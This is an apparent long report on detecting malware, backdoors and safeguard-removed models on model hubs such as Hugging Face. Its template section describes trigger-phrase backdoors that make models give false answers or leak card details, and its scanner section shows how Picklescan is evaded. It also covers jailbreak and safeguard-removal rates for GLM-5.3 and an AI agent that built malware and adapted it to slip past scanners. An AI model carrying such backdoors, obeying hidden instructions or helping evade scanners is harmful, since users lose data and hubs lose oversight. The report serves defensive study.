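The database is a poor guide to how common malware is. *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* (Douglas, 2026) explains that it also includes protest software and security-testing tools. Contributors also concentrate on different registries. By May 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had identified 188,538 malicious packages on npm but only 12 on PyPI. PyPI's own removals show that the real difference is much smaller.

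### What carries over to models

Malware is probably rare among model uploads too, so the same arithmetic applies. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day, so a scanner that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise 25 false alarms a day, not counting those from new versions of existing models. Malware may be more common on some platforms, though. OpenSourceMalware reports that after the first registries of add-on "skills" for AI agents opened in January 2026, one researcher found 386 malicious skills on one registry, ClawHub, in under four weeks.

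Copying well-known names also works on model hubs, as the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter showed. A hub can check for names that closely resemble popular ones, as the registries do, but it would also have to look at the account and the files, since people who modify models honestly also name their versions after the original.

Hubs also depend on outside reporters, such as HiddenLayer in the Privacy Filter case. A public database of malicious models, with a hash for each file, would let other hubs and companies find exact copies. It would also need weight fingerprints to find derivatives, which hashes would miss.

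The biggest difference is how long it takes to check an alert. A PyPI administrator can often confirm a report in about a minute by reading the suspicious lines of code. The same check works for a pickle file with hidden code or a script that comes with a model, but not for harmful behaviour stored in the weights, which nobody can read like code. A reviewer would have to run the model on many inputs and could still miss the one that triggers the behaviour. At an hour per alert, 25 false alarms a day would keep three people busy full time.

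Package malware also tends to leave visible signs, such as a connection to an unfamiliar server, and these often lead to its discovery. A coding model that occasionally writes insecure programs doesn't need to contact a server, and users who find the flaws might take them for ordinary mistakes. Removal times for packages are therefore very weak evidence of how long such a model would remain available.

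## Scanning model files for malware

Most known malware on model hubs is in code that accompanies the weights: the instructions in a pickle file, Python code that comes with the model, or the chat template, a small program that formats each conversation. A reviewer can read all three, but has to know to check them.

### How a model attacks the person who loads it

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding a Python object. These instructions can import and call Python functions, and Python runs them as it reads the file. An attacker can add a call that runs commands on the user's machine, and the user may not notice because the model still loads. Pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded only weights by default, which blocks most of these attacks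 for users who have updated.

Custom code is a more direct route. Existing software can't run a new model design, so the developer can put the necessary Python files in the model's repository. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. A user who turns it on is running a stranger's program, which can start before the library has read any weights. The setting also protects users only if the loading software enforces it correctly. In October 2026 Pillar Security, the company where Fogel works, reported that a model loader from Unsloth could run code even with trust disabled.

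A chat model reads one continuous text, so before each reply the chat template combines the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers. The template can also add text that never appears in the chat window. An attacker can use this to give the model secret instructions, and can have the template add them only when the user's message contains a particular phrase.

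A flaw in the program llama-cpp-python, patched in 2024, also let a template run code directly on the user's machine. Running templates in a restricted environment prevents that but can't prevent hidden instructions, because templates are meant to add text.

### What a poisoned template can do

In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on eighteen open-weight models without changing any weights. They asked each model 500 factual questions using the original and altered templates, each with and without the trigger phrase. Average accuracy was 90% with the original template and 15% when the phrase triggered the altered one. Without the phrase, the altered template made almost no difference to accuracy, so ordinary testing would probably not have exposed it.

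The wrong answers were fluent and plausible. One model named Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. The largest Llama model's accuracy fell from 97% to 0.2%, while a small Qwen model still got 68% right. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions well also tend to follow the hidden ones, but did not establish that one causes the other.

The consequences are worse when the model can act on the user's behalf. In one test, a web-browsing agent had to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials with the trigger, it sent the test card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual. It did not send the details in three trials without the trigger.

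Defences against malicious text in e-mails and web pages did little to stop the attack, because the template puts its instructions in the same place as the operator's. One defence cut the attack's success rate on a Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the model from completing any ordinary tasks. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face in June 2025. A week later the company replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system, but that it would consider the issue in future. LM Studio, whose program runs models on personal computers, said users were responsible for reviewing what they downloaded. Several poisoned test files later passed every scan on Hugging Face. Seventeen months after the first report, another researcher found attackers using the method on the site.

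### What safetensors fixes

Safetensors solves the pickle problem because its files contain no executable instructions. As Düzgün explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026), the loader also rejects any file longer than its header declares, so an attacker can't append a program to the end. GGUF loaders have no such rule and ignore any extra data.

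But safetensors protects only the weight file. The same repository can contain custom code, and the chat template is in a separate file that an attacker can alter just as easily. A repository can also offer both pickle and safetensors versions of the weights, and an old program may load the pickle version.

Hugging Face has not banned pickle, because many existing models and programs use it. It could still refuse pickle files in new repositories and leave the old ones available with a warning. Publishers would have to convert their weights before uploading, which is little work compared with training a model.

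### Hugging Face's scanners

Each time someone changes a repository, Hugging Face scans every file in it, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. A result can take a few minutes, and a file without a badge may be waiting for a scan or may have caused an error. If a scanner finds an unsafe file, the hub warns visitors and advises the owner to remove it. The page doesn't mention blocking downloads, so users can apparently still download the file.

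Several scanners examine each upload:

- ClamAV, a free antivirus program maintained by Cisco, looks for known malware. Cisco has extended it to cover threats specific to AI models.
- Picklescan, which Hugging Face runs itself, lists the functions that a pickle file would import, without running the file, and highlights suspicious ones.
- Guardian, made by the security company Protect AI, looks for dangerous code in pickle, Keras and other model formats.
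- JFrog, another security company, provides a scanner that analyses any code it finds in order to reduce false alarms.

Hugging Face has also sent files to VirusTotal, a service that checks them with many antivirus programs, as HiddenLayer noted.

These scanners have missed some attacks. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious pickle files that the hub had not marked as unsafe. Each gave an attacker remote control of the machine that opened it. The files used an unusual compression format, and Picklescan apparently did not recognise them as pickles, according to heise online's *Malicious ML models uncovered on development platform* (2025). The files were also damaged just after the malicious part. Python ran the malicious instructions before it reached the damage, but a scanner that has to read the whole file first would fail.

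PyTorch's standard loading function could not open these files either, and they looked like a trial of the method, so they may never have harmed anyone. But they exposed a general weakness. Picklescan checks files against a list of dangerous functions, so an attacker needs only one that is not on it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes how the company used such a function in a malicious test file and uploaded it without setting off a warning. A list of permitted functions is safer because the scanner rejects everything else, but it would also reject some legitimate models until someone extended the list.

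The scans may also miss large files. Hugging Face's page says the hub scans every file, but *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites the company's documentation for a 2-gigabyte limit on the virus scan. A user in the forum thread *ClamAV* had asked how the hub dealt with the same limit in the ClamAV program. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 9 billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so the limit would exclude many of the models people run at home.

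### Five malicious models in 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Of these, 226,310 contained GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious models, published by two accounts and downloaded 2,428 times in total by the next day. The publishers advertised all five as "uncensored" or "abliterated", the usual labels for models with their safeguards removed.

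An account called Mir2k had published two of the models. Each file had a Windows trojan after the weights, in a part of the file that programs such as llama.cpp don't read, so the model worked normally. The trojan could steal browser passwords, record the keyboard and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. The chat template included an instruction to begin every answer with a command, and the trojan ran only if the user copied that command into Windows and ran it.

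The other three models, from an account called timdedid, were identical and targeted people who use AI agents. When the user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. This could work only if the agent had permission to run commands and the model followed the instruction. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

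The Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads, or 80%. Düzgün's report notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the headline refers to the total as "2400+ victims". Many downloaders would also never have run the command, and some got a version without it, so nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

#### Why the dates matter

Mir2k uploaded the two files on 22 and 24 November with harmless chat templates and replaced the templates on the 26th. A reviewer who read both templates on the 25th would have approved them. Checking a model only at upload is therefore not enough, and neither is relying on a badge it received a week earlier.

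Repeating the existing scans would not have solved the problem, though. A GGUF file contains its own template, so Mir2k had to upload new versions of the files to change it, and Hugging Face scans every new version. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), antivirus and pickle scanners still raised no alert because they were not designed to find hidden instructions in a template.

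Checking file length could have caught both files on the day they arrived, because the trojans were there from the start. A GGUF file's header shows where the weights should end, and a hub can compare that position with the file's length in a fraction of a second, however large the model is. This would not have caught the timdedid models, which had no extra data, so a hub needs to check both the file's structure and its template.

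All five models were still online on 27 November, and Faisal reported the next day that Hugging Face had disabled them. By then the trojans had been available for at least three days in one case and five in the other, and the completed attack for at least one day. A copy of one timdedid file remained on Ollama, another platform that distributes models.

### An AI agent that published malware

Two days before Malspark's scan, JFrog reported malicious repositories that an AI agent had built and uploaded. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the agent as ARTEX, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and is designed to attack computers. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

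The agent first published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model, with code to steal passwords and access keys hidden in custom Python code, pickle files and the chat template. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the agent's own machine during a test. It sent the agent's keys and database password to a public repository on Hugging Face, which is how JFrog learned so much about the operation.

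The account then uploaded nine test repositories. Five hours after the first model, it published a second one without weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face displayed no warning. The malicious code was in the Python files, and anyone who loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` turned on would have run it. A hub therefore has to scan all the code in every repository, including those without a working model.

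Hugging Face disabled all thirteen repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of stolen data from a real victim. But the account could still publish five hours after its first malicious upload, which is longer than a typical malicious npm release stayed online in Santos-Grueiro's study. The agent seems to have learned from the first attempt, since the second model no longer contained the pickle files that scanners look for. An attacker who automates this cycle can test many variations against a hub's scanners in a day.

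The stolen data would have gone to a repository on Hugging Face. Many companies let their servers connect to Hugging Face to download models, so a firewall that blocks unfamiliar sites would not have stopped the theft. A company can prevent this by letting those servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### Why the counts differ so much

Published counts of dangerous models on Hugging Face range from five to more than 50,000. The higher figure comes from The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026).

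| Source of the count | Result | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | About 352,000 issues in 51,700 models | Anything "unsafe or suspicious" |
| JFrog | More than 100 models | Models that can run any code the attacker chooses |
| Malspark | 5 models | Attacks in GGUF files, confirmed by analysis |

Protect AI flagged 51,700 models, with an average of about seven warnings each. A warning may mean only that a file contains code or imports an unfamiliar function. According to Hugging Face's page on JFrog's scanner, code found inside model weights "is not always malicious". JFrog's scanner reportedly removed 96% of false alarms. Even if all 51,700 models were harmless and a filter cleared 96% of them, about 2,000 would still need checking.

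The counts also cover different files. Protect AI had examined over four million models by May 2026, more than the hub's total at the time, so its figure presumably includes several versions of some models or models that no longer exist. Many of its warnings concern pickle files. Malspark's figure covers attacks in GGUF files that were online on one day, so it excludes the thirteen repositories that JFrog reported, which Hugging Face had already disabled.

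Five is therefore a minimum for one kind of attack, and the scan may have missed templates with disguised hidden instructions. The 51,700 models are best treated as candidates for investigation. Neither number measures what share of the hub is malicious.

Still, confirmed attacks in GGUF files seem to be very rare, at about one in every 45,000 repositories with such files. Even a scanner that caught all five confirmed attacks and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless repositories would raise about 226 false alarms.

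### A checking routine for a hub

Chat templates are a good place to start because there are few of them. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted about 180,000 repositories with GGUF files on Hugging Face, but only 3,130 different chat templates. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports about 2,600 templates in January, so roughly six new ones appeared each day. At ten minutes each, one person could read the new templates in an hour a day and the existing ones in about three months of full-time work.

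Fogel and colleagues doubt that comparing templates with the developer's original is practical at scale, because many organisations customise theirs for good reasons. Their count suggests that customisation is less of a problem on a public hub, where most uploaders reuse an existing template. The greater risk is that an attacker would upload thousands of slightly different templates to overwhelm the reviewers. A hub could then review templates from established accounts first and hold back the rest.

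The full routine should run on every new version of a repository:

| Step | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each file's length with its header | Almost nothing | Data hidden in other parts of the file |
| Allow only approved functions in pickle files, and reject files the scanner can't read | Some honest publishers have to convert their files or appeal | Custom code and templates |
| Approve known chat templates automatically and have a person read new ones | About an hour a day after the backlog | Well-disguised instructions, or a flood of new templates |
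| Scan all Python code and installation scripts, even without weights | False alarms, as on package registries | Code that downloads its harmful part later |
| Run antivirus programs on files of every size | Computing time for very large files | New malware, and compressed or disguised copies |
| Block downloads after a confirmed detection | Staff have to handle appeals quickly | Copies that people have already downloaded |

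Blockport's *Malicious loader code in Hugging Face repo posed as OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer recommended checking repository code and installation scripts after finding the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The hub should also process uploads on isolated machines with no access to its other systems. In July 2026, attackers used a malicious dataset to break into one of Hugging Face's processing machines, an incident Elastic has analysed.

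### A checking routine for a downloader

Someone running one model at home can't do all of this, but a few habits would have stopped every attack described here. Companies can apply the same steps once, in an internal store of approved models, instead of relying on each employee to follow them.

| Step | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a link from the developer's own website, and check the account name | A minute or two | Stolen accounts, and derivatives the developer didn't make |
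| Prefer safetensors, and use PyTorch 2.6 or later | Some older models won't load | Custom code and templates |
| Leave `trust_remote_code` off unless someone has read the code | Some new designs won't run | Flaws in the loading software |
| Compare the chat template with the original developer's, or supply a trusted one | Ten minutes and some technical knowledge | Malware elsewhere in the file |
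| Record the exact version and its hash, and repeat the checks before updating | Updates arrive later | A file that was malicious from the start |
| Accept only models with a complete, clean scan | Delays while scans finish | Everything the hub's scanners miss |
| Run the model on a machine without real passwords or accounts | Setting up a separate machine | False or harmful answers |

Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* shows how a company can enforce the clean-scan rule automatically. On its own, the rule would have let through the second model from the ARTEX agent, so a clean scan should be a minimum requirement.

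Waiting a few days before installing each new version would also help. The delay has to start again whenever the publisher changes the file. Someone who waited three days only after Mir2k's first upload, on 22 November, could have downloaded the model on the 25th and updated it on the 26th, just after the template changed. Waiting is less risky for models than for software packages, since a new version of a model rarely contains an urgent security fix. But waiting works only if other people examine the file in the meantime, which they may never do for a model with few users.

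Düzgün has released gguf-radar, a free tool that checks GGUF files for suspicious templates and extra data. It can also rebuild a clean copy with the same weights. Cornelißen advises reading the tool's code and running it in isolation first, because it too is a new download from a little-known source.

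## Finding models that behave harmfully

A model can pass every malware scan and still help someone plan a robbery or turn a photograph of a colleague into a fake nude. Malware scanners look for malicious code, but here the harm comes from the text or images the model generates.

Researchers have mostly counted and tested models whose safeguards were removed so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. People also publish models built for one harmful purpose, such as generating sexual images of a real person. Someone could also publish a model that behaves harmfully only when a prompt contains a secret phrase.

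Searching names and tags is the easiest way to find harmful models. Tracing lineage and comparing weights take more work, and running each model to see how it behaves takes the most.

### Searching names and tags

People who upload models with their safeguards removed usually want an audience, so many put "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the model's name. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Hugging Face as a whole grew perhaps two- to fourfold in that time. New tools that let people without specialist knowledge remove a model's safeguards probably explain some of the faster growth in abliterated models.

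The number of models found depends on the search terms. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 models in July under a slightly wider set of tags. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) used a much longer list of keywords and found 8,608 repositories the year before. That list included "unlock" and "roleplay", so the search probably picked up some storytelling models with intact safeguards.

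In the same 2025 study, the top 5% of publishers accounted for over 60% of downloads. A hub with little time could check their models first.

Metadata can also reveal harmful image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the metadata of thousands of models on Hugging Face and Civitai and found a huge rise in easily available models for making deepfakes of real people. But this method works only if uploaders describe their models honestly. Keyword searches would miss the banned Civitai models that users re-uploaded as "Test model".

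### Following lineage

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for harmful models that aren't labeled as such. One example is a fine-tune of Mistral-7B. Its metadata didn't mention safeguards, but it did name the training dataset, a known collection of harmful material. In the team's tests, the model answered about 93% of harmful requests.

The team automated this kind of reasoning:

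1. They built a graph of 17,104 language models and related datasets from Hugging Face, with a link wherever someone had made one from another by fine-tuning, merging, compressing or copying.
2. They labelled 1,218 models as having no safeguards, along with 89 datasets that would weaken safeguards and 82 that would not.
3. They trained a neural network to predict the missing labels from each model's description and from the models and datasets it was linked to.

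The network classified 11,598 models as having no safeguards. Lin and colleagues tested a random 84 of these and found that all 84 had been classified correctly. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or about 400 models. The test also covered only models the network had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many the network missed.

These models made up 68% of the graph, so the graph can't be a typical sample of the hub. The count also includes base models that never had any safeguards. The most downloaded one was the original Mistral-7B, with over 19 million downloads. A user may get the same harmful answer from these base models as from models whose safeguards were removed, but a hub's operators have to separate the two to find out who removed a safeguard.

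Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI applications on the web and found that 52 used models without safeguards, for purposes including erotic role-play, help with hacking and writing malicious code.

Lineage doesn't help when an uploader lists neither the parent model nor the training data. It can also mislead, because someone could take a model whose safeguards were removed and train it to refuse again. A suspicious ancestor is therefore a good reason to test a model, but not enough to label it harmful.

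### How many safeguard-removed models there are

| Count | When | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| About 600 | 2024 | Models listed as abliterated |
| Over 6,000 | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated |
| Over 6,500 | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or similar |
| 8,608 | 2025 | Language models that match a long list of keywords |
| 11,598 | 2025 | Models that a lineage search classified as having no safeguards, including some base models |
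| Over 15,000 | 2026 | Entries in a public catalogue, including quantized and repackaged copies |

Only the first two rows are useful for measuring growth. The others count different things, so the fall from 8,608 to about 6,500 doesn't mean that such models became rarer.

Copies explain at least part of the catalogue's higher figure. If someone removes a model's safeguards and ten other people upload quantized versions, the catalogue may have eleven entries for what is essentially one model. A hub would want to count distinct models when planning its tests, but to remove this one it would need to find all eleven repositories. Even the highest count is only about 0.5% of the models on Hugging Face, and every count misses models with neither a revealing label nor a recorded link to a related model.

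### Comparing weights with the parent's

A hub can compare a suspicious model's weights with its parent's, as it would to check parentage, but a high similarity score is weak evidence of whether the model behaves harmfully. People can remove safeguards with changes so small that the model stays almost identical to its parent, and a legitimate quantized copy may differ from the parent by just as much.

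The difference between the two sets of weights is more informative. If a hub already has several versions of a model with the safeguards removed, it can check whether a new upload's weights differ from the parent's in the same direction. This could find unlabelled copies of models that the hub has already tested.

Nobody seems to have measured how many false alarms this would cause across a whole hub. The comparison also can't show what an unfamiliar change does. A fine-tune that answers nurses' questions about dangerous drug doses might resemble one that answers any question about poisons, so the hub has to run the models to tell them apart.

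### Testing behaviour

In a behavioural test, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how many it answers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports testing 20 modified models this way, with requests about subjects such as election disinformation, crime and evading regulations. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters were as compliant as others with 70 billion.

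Unmodified models answered almost a fifth of the requests, so one harmful answer doesn't show that anyone has removed a model's safeguards. A hub could instead send 20 requests and flag any model that answers at least ten. If each model answered at its group's average rate, and each answer were independent of the others, this test would flag an unmodified model about once in 500 tests and miss a modified one less than once in 1,000.

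Real models vary more than this calculation assumes. An unmodified model with weak safeguards might answer half the requests, and fine-tunes of it made in good faith would probably do the same. The hub can allow for this by testing the parent model on the same requests. If the parent answers two out of 20 and the derivative answers 17, somebody has almost certainly weakened the safeguards, though perhaps by accident during ordinary fine-tuning.

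Lin and colleagues considered it impractical to test every model. They cite 700,000 language models on Hugging Face in June 2024 and allow at least ten minutes to install each one, which comes to 13 years on a single machine. A hub with many machines could manage this more easily. At ten minutes each, installing the 2,500 new models added each day would occupy about 17 machines, and 30 machines could install the models from the 44,000 repositories that account for nearly all downloads in about ten days.

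These are minimum figures because they leave out the time needed to generate and grade the answers, and because the largest models need far more than one ordinary machine. A hub could save some work by testing one quantized copy from each group of near-identical files, but it would then miss a model designed to misbehave only at a particular precision.

### GLM-5.3 with and without its safeguards

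In September 2026 Anthropic published tests of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China). The model can find and exploit software flaws with little human help. According to Stokel-Walker, it built working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the original model refused over 90% of clearly harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. After Anthropic removed the safeguards, it refused only 2% to 12%, and its performance on science questions did not fall. An ordinary test of the model's abilities would therefore not have revealed the change.

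A separate set of tests used simulated cyberattacks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The 64% came from a technique that left the weights unchanged, and the 100% came from the version without safeguards. Anthropic made 50 attempts with each technique, so the true refusal rate behind the 100% result could be as high as about 6%, which is consistent with the 2% to 12% in the other test.

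Removing the safeguards raised compliance with direct requests from under 10% to around 90% or more. For an attacker who already knew the simplest trick for bypassing the safeguards, compliance rose only from 64% to 100%. A hub that tests only direct requests would therefore overestimate both the original model's safety and the difference between the two versions.

The same techniques did not work on Claude, Anthropic's model, when its safeguards were on. Some were impossible because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights. Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits commercially from the argument that closed models are safer. But anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests on GLM-5.3, and one person who published a modified version claims it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within Anthropic's range.

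Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared online within days of its release, according to Vonk. When a powerful model comes out, a hub could prepare a set of test requests, record the original model's answers, and test popular derivatives as they arrive. If it waited for complaints before testing, it would be too late to prevent the first downloads.

### What AI Forensics found on Spaces

People can misuse many models without downloading them, by running them in a Hugging Face Space. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics published an audit of Spaces that examined the safeguards in their code, what the underlying models would do, and what users asked for.

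*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task, then used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of those that produced images or video. Of nearly 500 Spaces, only 3% showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked the user's prompt or picture. The few that checked their output usually relied on a standard filter that blocks sexually explicit images.

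GLM-5.2 may have misread some of the code. A code review can also miss a filter inside the model or in an outside service that the Space uses. The second part of the audit addresses some of this uncertainty by testing how the models behave.

Bouchaud and Semenzin identified the models behind the nine image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and a plain six-word request to undress her. Seven of the nine complied. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse requests like this.

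Nine models can't represent all the image editors on the hub, but these nine powered the Spaces that visitors were most likely to see. Their developers may not have removed any safeguards. An image editor that was never trained to refuse will undress someone in a photo as readily as one whose safeguards were removed, but a search for "uncensored" models would miss it.

#### What users asked the decoy Spaces to do

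Finally, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual, and recorded what people asked for. Every user received an error message instead of an image. The researchers kept the submissions but no account names or internet addresses.

In one week they collected 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A Google model, Gemma 4, classified them, and the researchers checked some of its answers by hand. The results were:

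- 73% of all requests were sexual.
- 83% of the sexual requests sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 53, targeted a minor.
- 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound, because Spaces that advertise sexual content would presumably attract more of these requests. That is reasonable for such Spaces but not for image editing in general. People can remove a background with a mainstream product, but they have to look elsewhere for edits those products refuse to make. People who received an error may also have reworded their request and tried again, so a few persistent users could account for many of the submissions.

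The researchers could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. But if only a tenth of the requests to undress someone involved a real person, that would still be about 65 potential victims or repeated attempts in a week, from a few Spaces that nobody had promoted. Because few of the pictures showed public figures, a filter that recognises celebrities would protect almost none of the people in them.

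### Testing Spaces automatically

Hugging Face has reportedly said that it would not be technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across its whole platform. A senator's letter to the company, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), attributes this statement to reporting by the magazine WIRED. According to the letter, Hugging Face also acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards.

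One argument for the company's position is that a Space can contain any code its owner chooses. The hub would have to find where each program receives a prompt and where it produces an image, and the owner could change both at any time.

In August AI Forensics built a prototype that avoids much of this problem by testing each Space from the outside. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes the approach (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery). The tester submits a picture of a clothed person with a request to undress them. One program then checks the result for sexual content, and another measures whether the face still matches the original. A Space fails only if the result is sexual and the face matches, because a sexual image of an invented person does not expose anyone.

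The prototype can operate most Spaces automatically. Of 55 trending image-editing Spaces, 83% used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests to an application. The other nine or so would need a different connection or a human tester. Bouchaud and Faddoul ran the prototype on Hugging Face and found several Spaces that could undress people.

The prototype shows that automatic testing can work but not how well, because its error rates, its cost and the number of Spaces it tested are unpublished. Some weaknesses are clear from its design. The tester has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, and a nudity detector can miss degrading images in which the person stays dressed. The system also can't detect Spaces that create fake images of celebrities from a name rather than an input picture.

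False alarms should be less of a problem than they are for malware. Suppose that 70% of popular image editors can undress people, and that the test catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. About 98% of its alerts would then be right. Even if only 10% of the Spaces could do this, two thirds of the alerts would be right. The hub could reduce false alarms further by having someone repeat the test on each flagged Space before acting.

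The prototype weakens Hugging Face's reported statement as a reason for doing nothing. It doesn't disprove the statement, because testing a Space is different from filtering every request users send to it. But the hub could test image-editing Spaces when they first appear and after each change, and require a filter on those that fail. Owners might try to recognise the test and return a harmless picture, so the hub would need to vary its pictures and wording and send some tests from ordinary-looking accounts.

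Hubs can't responsibly test for child sexual abuse material this way, because they would have to try to generate it, which would be a crime in many countries. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes looking for signs of illegal training images in a model's weights and internal calculations, without generating an image. The proposal still needs controlled experiments, so hubs have no proven test of this kind yet.

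### What a clean result means

If a hub sends a model 300 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers, it can be fairly confident that the model's true failure rate is below about 1%, by the 3/n rule.

A 1% failure rate may still be too high for a popular model. If people sent it 10,000 similar requests a day, it could give up to 100 harmful answers.

The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. A model that refuses 300 direct questions in English may answer them in another language or in a long conversation. GLM-5.3 refused most direct requests, but a simple technique got it to comply 64% of the time. A hub therefore has to base its test requests on how people actually misuse models, and replace some of them regularly so that uploaders can't train a model to pass.

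A hub can't rule out a hidden trigger by sending a model ordinary requests, however many it sends, because the model will pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. For example, someone could train a coding model to write secure programs unless the prompt contains three particular words, in which case it adds a security hole. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word sequences, and trying them all at a thousand prompts a second would take about 4,000 years.

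A hub can still guess likely triggers, such as company names, dates and common commands, and compare the model's answers with and without them. This may catch careless attackers. It may also catch attacks aimed at a predictable group of victims, because the trigger for such an attack has to be something those people would type.

A hub that publishes a test result should state what it tested instead of calling the model safe. A label could read "refused 291 of 300 direct requests in English" and give the date, the exact version and the parent model's score on the same requests. Users would then know that the test didn't cover Spanish, and a company that wanted to use the model as a coding agent would know that it still had to test the model's code.

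## Deciding what to remove, restrict or leave up

If a hub's tests show that a derivative answers almost every harmful request, deleting the model is only one of the hub's options. Under Hugging Face's content policy, staff can ask the owner for changes, lower the model in rankings, add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, restrict interactions, disable the model or suspend the account. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, lists these options on its page *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*. Owners can also gate a model by requiring people to identify themselves or accept terms before downloading it.

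### What each option prevents and costs

| Action | What it prevents | What it costs honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning label | People opening the model by accident | An extra click |
| Drop it from search and rankings | Discovery by people who are browsing | Useful research becomes harder to find, and the owner may not know why |
| Turn off the browser demo and one-click deployment | Misuse by people who can't run a model themselves | People without suitable hardware lose access too |
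| Gate the download | Anonymous downloads, if someone checks identities | Delay, loss of privacy and broken automatic downloads |
| Disable the model | New downloads from this hub | Projects that fetch the model stop working, and researchers can't study it |
| Ban the account | More uploads under the same name | The publisher's harmless models disappear as well |

The mildest actions do little to stop a determined person. ConductAtlas describes the click-through page for sensitive models as a disclosure tool, not a verified access control. Gating is stronger only if someone checks the details people enter. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, point out that hubs did not verify contact details and suggest that such gates may amount to "friction theatre". For Meta's Llama 2, Hugging Face used a stricter gate that admitted only e-mail addresses on an approved list.

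Even a strict access gate fails once one approved user shares the model file. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to researchers, but a copy soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Gates are therefore better at keeping casual users out than at keeping a model secret.

### What the written rules depend on

Gorwa and Veale write that moderators can judge a model by what its developer intended, how people have already misused it, or what people could do with it. Intent is the easiest to assess because uploaders often state it in the model's name or description. Moderators have to watch what happens outside the hub to find actual misuse, and they need testing or foresight to estimate potential misuse. Some rules depend on other factors, such as a file's contents or the consent of the person it depicts.

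| Rule | What decides the case |
|---|---|
| PyPI on malware | The code in the package, even if someone wrote it for research |
| npm on security tools | The code, and whether the maintainer declared it |
| GitHub on attack code | Whether people are using it in an attack under way |
| GitHub on AI tools for sexual abuse or terrorism | The project's purpose, judged in context |
| Hugging Face on hacking | The content's purpose, or whether it tries to generate malicious code |
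| Hugging Face on sexual content | The consent of the person depicted |
| Civitai on real people | Whether the model depicts a real person at all |

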